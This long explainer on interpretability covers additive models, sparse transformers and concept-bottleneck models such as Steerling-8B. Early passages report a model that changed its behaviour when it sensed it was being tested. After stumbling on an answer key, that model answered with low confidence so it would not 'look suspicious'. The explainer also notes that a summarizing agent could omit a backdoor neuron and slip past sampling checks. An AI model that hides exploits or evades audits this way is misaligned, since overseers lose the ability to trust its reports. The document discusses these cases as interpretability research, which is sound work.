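This judgment about usefulness comes from people who had tried the alternative for a year, so it should be taken seriously. It doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible, and lacking one makes some results hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten notes that when Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more common. Nobody could say whether the suppression had removed 1 per cent of the awareness or all of it, so nobody knew how the model would behave without any test awareness.

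### Handing the reading to AI

An AI agent can read 286,000 descriptions per token, which is too many for a person. Agents already wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments on networks "at agentic scale". If agents can also work out how the neurons interact and report the result on a page, a person won't need to read all the descriptions.

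Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and thinks AI tools could break them into manageable pieces, according to *Media Monitor*. At Google DeepMind, Been Kim had chess grandmasters study concepts from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, with no verbal explanation. They got better at such puzzles, though it's hard to say how fully they understood the concepts. So people can learn something from a very strong model without reading its parts.

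A shorter account of a whole network might not exist, however. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while its knowledge ends up in millions of weights. The code explains how the network came about but not what it learned. An agent asked for a one-page summary will produce one whether or not a shorter account exists, so the reader needs a way to tell a good summary from one that only reads well.

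AI-written descriptions of the same feature can conflict. On Neuronpedia, a public site that collects them, one model labels a Gemma 3 feature as responding to rare, formal words, while another labels it as responding to the word "a" before technical or descriptive nouns. For a different feature, one label is "cost per" and the other describes it as responding to content words in general. These examples don't show how often labels conflict, but a summary built on such labels would repeat their mistakes.

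Correct labels may not be enough either. In *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic asked a model the color of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to relate to the screen color code for green, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for that code.

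They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five look-alike features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to affect the answer. They scored where it placed the right one:

score = (place − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Opus scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most, on a scale where zero is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Its score improved to 0.355 with information about which later features each one feeds and which words it directly promotes. In a group of five, this means the right answer's average rank improved from 2.8 to 2.4. The test covered only ten groups, but it suggests that an agent reading the usual descriptions could easily build its summary around the wrong parts.

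Developers can also bypass the parts by training one model to translate another's activations into English. In the Mythos investigation, after the model had stumbled on an answer key, the translator's output included the thought that a confident answer would "look suspicious", and the model did then answer correctly with low confidence. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, the translator is itself a black box, and it tends to guess when it can't decode an activation. If it's a copy of the model it translates, it may also share that model's reasons for hiding something.

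A summary built from readable neurons is easier to check than a direct translation, because each statement can refer to particular neurons, which a person can switch off to see what happens. That is a good reason to want readable parts even if no one ever reads most of them. Relying on the summary also shifts an operator's trust from the model to the summarizer and whoever tests it.

Checking a random sample of the descriptions would give that tester a fair idea of their average quality, but would probably miss a single important neuron. If an agent left a backdoor neuron out of its summary, and the tester checked 300 of the 286,000 neurons at random, the chance of including that neuron would be about one in a thousand. The tester would do better to ask the agent for predictions about inputs it hasn't seen, and to choose those inputs without its help.

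## What restricting a model's form gains and costs

Developers can restrict what a model can compute so that a person can follow the calculation directly, instead of relying on an AI agent to summarize the finished model. This works best on tables of data, where every column already means something to people.

### One curve per column

An additive model makes its prediction by adding up separate effects:

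y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Each x is one column of the table, such as age, and each f is a curve fitted in training. The linear credit score is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The curves may bend, but the effect of one column can't depend on the others. An additive model therefore can't represent the hidden-layer credit score, in which the same late payment lowered Ana's score by 65 points and raised Ben's by ten. In return, a person can print each curve and read the column's effect from it.

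Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The table had 46 columns. They also let ten pairs of columns, such as age and cancer, have a joint effect, which a person can read as a heat map. The sum is a risk score, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

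Take an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C. The starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. The patient's age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. Suppose that the other terms come to zero, apart from asthma. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The sizes of the asthma effect below are invented:

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
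|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −1.15 | 24% |
| Deleted | −0.85 | 30% |
| Changed by doctors to +0.3 | −0.55 | 37% |

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the records didn't show how they would have fared without that treatment. The model, which was meant to help decide whom to admit, would therefore have classed people with asthma as safe to send home.

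A rule-learning program had already found the asthma pattern in a 1990s study. Neural networks were the most accurate models in that study, and the researchers knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma. They still refused to use one on patients, because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. The additive model revealed two similar patterns that the earlier study had missed, which suggests that they were right to worry. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

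Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, so a doctor can't infer causes from them, and that some curves would change if someone added or removed columns and retrained the model. Deleting the asthma term to repair the model may also leave part of asthma's effect in place, because the table had a column for wheezing.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome (death, or readmission to hospital within 30 days) above a random patient who didn't.

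| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The people who made the comparison had helped develop the additive method, and they compared it with other methods available in 2015. Methods for making predictions from tabular data have improved since, so the gap may be different today.

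The readmission model also shows that a model with a readable form can still be too large for anyone to take in, since it has more than 4,000 terms. Its predictions for single patients are easier to follow, because usually fewer than a hundred terms matter for each patient. For one high-risk patient, the top six terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or its treatment, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four.

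### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such results are normal. She calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, especially for structured data with meaningful columns. She argues from underspecification that if many different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them will often be simple enough to understand.

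Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 2 per cent of forms with two entries.

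Rudin also uses COMPAS to argue against explaining a black box afterwards. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race can help predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. If COMPAS had been a published set of rules, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

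Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule, which is close to a ban because such a proof is very hard. Her evidence supports a milder version well, one that would require developers to seriously try a simple model first.

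When many models are equally accurate, a simple one is likely, though not certain, to be among them. This argument should work best where the outcome depends heavily on chance or on factors missing from the data, as with re-arrest, because a complex model can then add little accuracy. Simple models also go unused because they are harder to profit from. Rudin points out that a company can charge for each COMPAS score but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy.

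### Why the argument doesn't carry over directly to text and images

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. But the simple models that work on tables don't suit images. If a photograph of a cat is stored as a table row with one column for each pixel, the brightness of pixel 5,000 means nothing on its own, and it may change completely if the cat moves slightly to the left. Text has the same problem. A model that adds up a separate score for each word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same total.

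Most of the meaning in text and images comes from combinations of words or pixels, which an additive model can't represent. A readable and accurate language model might still exist among the many that fit the same data. A program can search through short lists of rules, but nobody knows how to search for a language model of this kind. Researchers who want readable language models have therefore kept the transformer and restricted its parts.

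### Making neurons compete

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the rule that turns a neuron's total into its activation, so that the neurons in a layer compete. The new rule multiplies each total by a share between 0 and 1. The shares in a layer add up to 1, and the largest totals get nearly all of it. These are rough results for a layer of four neurons:

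| Totals | Activations |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

A feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving features their own neurons.

To test this, the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They called the neuron interpretable if, within a minute or two, they found one rule that explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent with the restricted form. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The researchers examined 60 neurons in each version, so this last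 difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

On its own, the new rule made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers recovered the loss by rescaling the activations afterwards, but rescaling also magnifies the small, spread-out patterns that the new rule had shrunk. They came to think that part of the recovery happened because superposition had returned in weak activations. The design had made some features easier to see and others harder. The researchers later lost confidence in their test because it covered only strong activations.

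In this experiment's ordinary models, about a third of the neurons passed at every size from one layer to 50 billion parameters. By this quick and generous test, neurons in ordinary models became no harder to read as the models grew, although the benefit of the readable design seemed to shrink.

### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights at first and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these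 models connects to a few dozen others at most, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, fixing the deleted parts at their average activations. They chose which parts to keep through a second round of training, which lowered a combination of the task error and the size of the circuit. At the same task error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

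One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or similar small units) and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

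A circuit for closing lists gave stronger evidence, because the researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. In Python, a simple list ends with one closing bracket, and a list nested inside another ends with two. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. As an invented example, suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten pieces of text average 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 pieces, the average drops to 0.05 and the model wrongly writes only one.

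The full model did fail on long lists in this way, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. If a comment before the list contained stray opening brackets, the full model also wrote two brackets where one was correct. Studying the circuit therefore revealed something true of the whole model that was not obvious from its normal behavior.

These are favorable cases, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They studied each by hand for about a day. Even so, the main components for counting brackets had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so such a circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

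### Small circuits that give the wrong account

Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits again, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning had created an ability that the model's training did not require.

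A second test used sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. The full model got 81 per cent right even on sentences where both people had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut. But many of the circuits that pruning found used only the shortcut and failed almost completely on those sentences.

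The 16-fold figure therefore reflects the size of the circuits that pruning can find, which may be smaller than the ones the model uses. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training, and adds that setting deleted parts to zero may have made it worse. OpenAI set them to their averages instead.

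Sparse models can also be tested without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They removed one weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight, first only where the rule applied and then only where it didn't. If the rule is good, the first restoration should recover most of the lost performance and the second should recover little.

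Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, which reverses 80 per cent of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else reverses only 10 per cent. The rule passes, because the researchers required at least 75 per cent where the rule applies and at most 25 per cent elsewhere. They repeated the test on new text and counted only the weights that passed reliably.

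| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share a design and a dataset. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but about nine in ten of the weights remaining in the sparse model still had no such rule.

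### What moves the curve

The results for sparse models show a tradeoff between capability and readability. Gao and colleagues measure capability by the loss on ordinary text from the training data, and readability by how small the circuits are. Some changes move a model along the tradeoff curve, improving one at the expense of the other. Others shift the whole curve outward, so a model can improve on both.

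| Change | Capability | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Force more weights to zero, total size fixed | Falls | Rises |
| Enlarge the model, number of nonzero weights fixed | Rises | Rises |
| Train on more text | Rises | Usually falls |

The second row counts against the claim that scale makes explanations less likely, since size helped in these designed models. Ten million connections shared among ten thousand neurons give each an average of a thousand. Shared among a million neurons, they give each an average of ten, and training has more freedom to choose which connections to keep. The third row shows that a designed model can also become harder to read as it learns more, like the image network whose readability declined during training.

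Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put numbers on a similar trade-off by limiting how many neurons could be active at once. They trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying the width of the layers and the number of active neurons. The results roughly fit

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is proportional to the number of neurons in a layer and K is the number allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent if the width stays the same. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels the rise.

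The most closely studied model had 8,192 neurons in each layer and used eight at a time. GPT-4o-mini described a sample of these neurons, then used each description to guess which passages activated that neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
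| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

At equal loss, the sparse model was much more readable, but it needed eight times as many neurons. About 12 neurons were typically enough to reproduce the model's answer on an individual prompt. The three ordinary models differ only in width, which makes them a rare comparison, and the wider ones scored higher on readability. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty from testing 100 neurons in each model, but they are weak evidence against the idea that larger models have less readable neurons by default.

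Widening has limits. In Korznikov and colleagues' widest models with eight active neurons, nearly a quarter of the neurons almost never activated, so much of the added width was wasted.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for such blocks do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it, and they don't expect weight-sparse models to match the ability of the leading models.

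Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a problem. The outward shift of the curve has therefore been shown only in small models, and nobody knows whether it continues to the size of a current chatbot. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

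Gao doesn't aim to replace ordinary models. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a special model a downside, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead tries to use sparsity to study ordinary models, by splitting a trained model's weights into sparse factors.

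The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the method still involves the cost of training the sparse one.

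## What routing predictions through named concepts gains and costs

A model with sparse weights has fewer connections to trace, but someone still has to work out what each neuron represents. Developers of a concept bottleneck model instead start with a list of concepts and give each one its own entry in a layer that every prediction has to pass through.

### Correcting one entry

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues built such models to grade knee X-rays and to identify birds. The bird model first estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, from a photograph. A linear layer then chooses the species from those attributes alone.

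Suppose the model gives a bird 0.9 for black wings, 0.2 for a red shoulder patch and 0.6 for a thick beak, and scores two species as follows (the numbers are invented):

red-winged blackbird = 2 × black wings + 4 × red patch = 2.6

crow = 3 × black wings + thick beak = 3.3

The model answers "crow". A birdwatcher who can see the red patch changes its entry to 1, which raises the blackbird's score to 5.8 and corrects the answer to "blackbird". She can do this without knowing how the model got from pixels to attributes, which the bottleneck doesn't show.

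Koh and colleagues found that these models could compete with ordinary ones on accuracy. The models also estimated the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to ordinary networks did, so ordinary training had left this information harder to read.

A strict bottleneck can also discard information that the task needs but the concept list omits, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model with no concepts for tails could not distinguish two species that differ only in their tails. One remedy is to add a second channel of unnamed features and discourage it during training from duplicating the concepts. This keeps the extra information but leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

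### A "sports" entry that also carries gender

A named entry can hold more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" entry that also carries hidden information about gender. Suppose the entry is 0.9 in passages about men's teams and 0.7 in passages about women's teams. The label is right in both cases, but if the next layer multiplies the entry by 5 when it scores the word "he", the entry adds 4.5 to the score in passages about men's teams and 3.5 in passages about women's, so the model is using the "sports" entry to help choose a pronoun.

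An operator would see that the "sports" entry raised the score of "he". That is numerically correct, and changing the entry would have exactly the predicted effect. But the explanation is misleading, because an auditor checking whether the model relied on gender would find no entry named "gender".

Leakage happens because the loss on the final answer rewards an entry for carrying any useful information. Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the two halves separately and giving the second half the true concept labels as input. But the second half then never learns to handle the first half's mistakes.

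### Naming the contents of a trillion tokens

Developers can list the attributes of birds, but nobody had a list of everything that text can be about, so early bottlenecks for language models were narrow. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2025 bottleneck by Chung-En Sun and colleagues whose concepts for sorting news were categories such as sport and business. Another recent model, PRISM, builds each prediction from unnamed, learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that such models belong to one family, and notes that developers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core of language models.

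Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is a much larger attempt, with 8 billion parameters. It writes by filling in blanks, 64 tokens at a time. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

Madsen and colleagues made the list of concepts with a system called Atlas:

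1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each one with words for its subject, purpose and tone. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon got tags such as "anime", "storytelling" and "lure-use".
2. They grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that didn't hang together. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
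3. They trained a smaller model to recognize these concepts, and used it to label the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

The resulting labels are only roughly accurate. A language model rated them from 1 to 5 on new passages, and the average was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Madsen and colleagues counted a 2 as a success, although their instructions to the model define it as "weakly present". The same model had written the original tags, but people who rated small samples of the earlier labels gave slightly higher scores than it did.

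The team also asked people to judge the concepts and their names. Nine people saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55 per cent of their responses they reported a recognizable idea, and in 17 per cent they called the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 of the concepts, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that people had written. Atlas therefore named lists of words at least as well as people did in this comparison, but some of the lists may not express a coherent idea.

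### Taking one score apart

Steerling's concept module sits after the last layer, just before the step that scores every possible token. It splits the model's internal state at that point, h, into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed direction, which the module multiplies by how active the concept is. The known part is the sum of these scaled directions for the named concepts. The unknown part is the same sum for 101,196 further concepts, which the model forms during training and nobody names in advance. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

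The final scoring step is linear, so each token's score is the sum of what each part contributes. In an invented example, the model has to complete "The club has agreed a new …".

| Part | Added to "deal" | Added to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Contract negotiation (known) | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| All unknown concepts | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total score | 8.0 | 5.0 |

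Football's activation might be 0.5, and its direction might have an alignment of 2 with "deal" and 6 with "goal", which gives the 1.0 and 3.0. The model chooses "deal". The table shows exactly how that would change if someone deleted contract negotiation and held everything else fixed. The scores would be 4.0 for "deal" and 5.5 for "goal", so the model would choose "goal".

However, this exactness isn't evidence that the concepts are right. The residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. If the module wrongly detected cookery in this sentence, the residual would change to compensate, and the model would still write "deal". The split is informative only if training has made the concepts match their labels and account for most of the prediction.

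Madsen and colleagues therefore add three losses to the usual one:

total loss = prediction + concept + reconstruction + independence

The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label covers a passage and not a single token, so the module has to combine its estimates. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for football, the probability that football appears at least once is

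1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out. The independence loss penalizes the unknown part for varying with the known part, so that the two don't carry the same information.

Training also drops the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, the team often replaced the module's estimates with the true labels, much as Koh and colleagues had done. The model has no true labels when it writes new text, so the team phased this out towards the end of training, which made leakage possible again.

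### From a bad output to a suppressed concept

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how an operator could respond when the model writes something harmful, such as instructions for making explosives. The operator first lists the concepts that contributed most to the passage and looks up related training documents. The operator then suppresses the concepts responsible and runs the prompt again, without retraining the model.

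To suppress a concept, the system pushes the model's later layers away from the concept's direction and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. It leaves alone the scores of tokens that the concept lowers. Plain subtraction would raise those scores too, so suppressing contract negotiation in the example would needlessly raise "goal" from 5.0 to 5.5. When Madsen and colleagues tried plain subtraction on a concept for academic publishing, it promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints".

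An operator can also push the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction while the text is still blank. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows one prompt steered towards five subjects. In Madsen and colleagues' first tests, though, steering damaged the text, and some rarer concepts did not become active at any strength, so they had to train the model further on examples of steering. A language model then scored the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2 on each measure.

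| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the extra training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the two did about equally well overall. Steering needed extra training because the layers before the final scoring step didn't reliably respond to each concept's direction, even though that direction already helped produce the scores.

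Combining concepts may be riskier still. Hewitt found two vectors that each steered an ordinary language model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Steerling also adds directions when an operator asks for several concepts at once. Hewitt didn't test Steerling, and its training may make combinations more predictable, but an operator would be wise to check each one.

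The other two kinds of tracing are also weaker than they sound. To find which words of the prompt mattered, Steerling adds up gradients along a path from a blank to the actual word. The model was trained on blanks and words but never on the mixtures of the two that lie between them, although Madsen and colleagues say it was trained on the states along this path. Replacing the word with a blank and recording the change would avoid the problem.

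Tracing Steerling's output to training data finds similar passages, but the team doesn't claim that these caused the output. By the team's definition, tracing should find passages that Steerling itself represents as similar, but the search index holds another model's representations of 11 billion passages, and a small network translates Steerling's internal state to match. If a harmful answer came from certain documents, the search might return different ones on the same subject.

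### Four measures that improve with size

To test whether this kind of interpretability persists as models get larger, Madsen and colleagues trained a diffusion model like Steerling and an ordinary model that predicts the next token, each at many sizes, with and without the module. They say the tests cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the small models with concepts cover only a 31-fold range. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so predicting its results required extrapolating far beyond that range.

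In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), all four measures improved with compute on both designs. Larger models were better at detecting the named concepts and at keeping the known and unknown parts distinct. More data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words its direction promotes. The table compares Steerling with two predictions from the smaller diffusion models.

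| Measure | Better if | Predicted from total compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the prediction outside the residual | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between names and promoted words (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

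This is good evidence that a model designed to be interpretable needn't become less so as it grows. But the fits are rough. Among the small models, total compute accounted for 49 to 75 per cent of the variation, and size and data together accounted for 62 to 94 per cent.

The company's statement that overlap was better than predicted is true only of the prediction from total compute. Steerling's overlap was about two and a half times what the other fit predicted, and that fit described the small diffusion models' overlap more closely. Later training to follow instructions made the overlap worse, raising it to 2.86.

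The detection error is hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, and the labeling model assigned only about eight to each passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023, so Steerling's rounded score of 0.002 doesn't show how well it finds the right eight.

The third measure gives credit for concepts without names:

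share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the invented example, the known concepts add 5 to "deal", the unknown ones 2 and the residual 1. Together, the known and unknown concepts contribute 7/8 of the total, or 88 per cent, the same as Steerling's average, but the named concepts contribute only 5/8, or 63 per cent. Someone could study the unknown concepts after training and name them too, but those names would be post-hoc explanations, which Guide Labs set out to avoid.

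For the fourth measure, the language model that had named the concepts also judged whether the words matched the names. A "sports" entry that also encodes gender could score well on all four measures, because none of them directly tests for such leakage.

The measures also cover only the module, although most of the computation happens in the 32 layers below it. The example shows that the concept "contract negotiation" favored the word "deal", but not how the model identified the sentence as being about a contract.

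Keeping the list of concepts fixed probably helps the larger models. The smallest model has to fit about 135,000 directions into 320 dimensions, while Steerling has 4,096 dimensions for the same number. Guide Labs suggests the extra dimensions may explain why larger models separate concepts better. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for the fixed vocabularies of ordinary models. If the list grew with the model, this advantage might disappear.

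### What the module costs

The module's share of the parameters also falls as models grow, because the list of concepts stays fixed. The module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model whose other layers have 10 million, but only 4 per cent of Steerling's. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. In the present design each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million concepts would take about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as Steerling has now. The team would have to compress them, as it already does for the unknown concepts.

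Comparing models with and without the module, Madsen and colleagues conclude that its small performance penalty stays fixed as models grow. They acknowledge that the module is far too big for the smallest models, which raises their losses and makes models with the module seem to improve faster with scale than they really do.

Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 10 per cent below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It beats LLaMA 2 7B, which scores 48.2, but is well behind OLMo 2 7B, which scores 67.3. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averages 33.6 on six other benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five comparable models.

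The module may not have caused these gaps. Steerling was trained with less compute, its first round of training included little mathematics or code, and the team blanked out too much of the text late in that round. A more direct test removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The model therefore depended on information that its concepts didn't capture, even though it had three unnamed concepts for every named one.

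### Would an ordinary model do as well?

Guide Labs produced all of these results, and it now has a product that gives it a further stake in them. Eight days before Madsen and colleagues first released their technical report, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on Steerling-8B.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post that shares its title with the company's announcement, is more skeptical. It compares the module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the final step, and warns that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this goes too far, because deleting a concept while holding the residual fixed does change the scores. But the concern about decisions is reasonable, because earlier layers may determine what the model writes in some other way, and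 the module may then only translate the result into named concepts.

The four measures only work on models that have the module, so they can't show whether ordinary models become harder to understand as they grow. A fairer comparison would attach the same module to a finished ordinary model and train only the module, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. If the named concepts accounted for as much of the prediction as they do in Steerling, ordinary training would already have produced the structure, and Guide Labs would mainly have labeled it. If they accounted for much less, the company's case against ordinary training would be considerably stronger.

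One of Madsen and colleagues' smaller experiments partly supports their side. When they phased out the true labels completely during initial training, the model performed just as well, but the score for how well names matched promoted words stalled at about 2.6 out of 5. When they kept the labels in half the time, the score reached 3.7. So good predictions didn't guarantee that the module's directions would match their names, though an ordinary model might still represent football or contracts in directions of its own.

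They also cite contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues. In that study, groups of neurons that recur across models became more selective, and closer to having a single meaning, as the models grew.

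## Do explanations help the people who operate the system?

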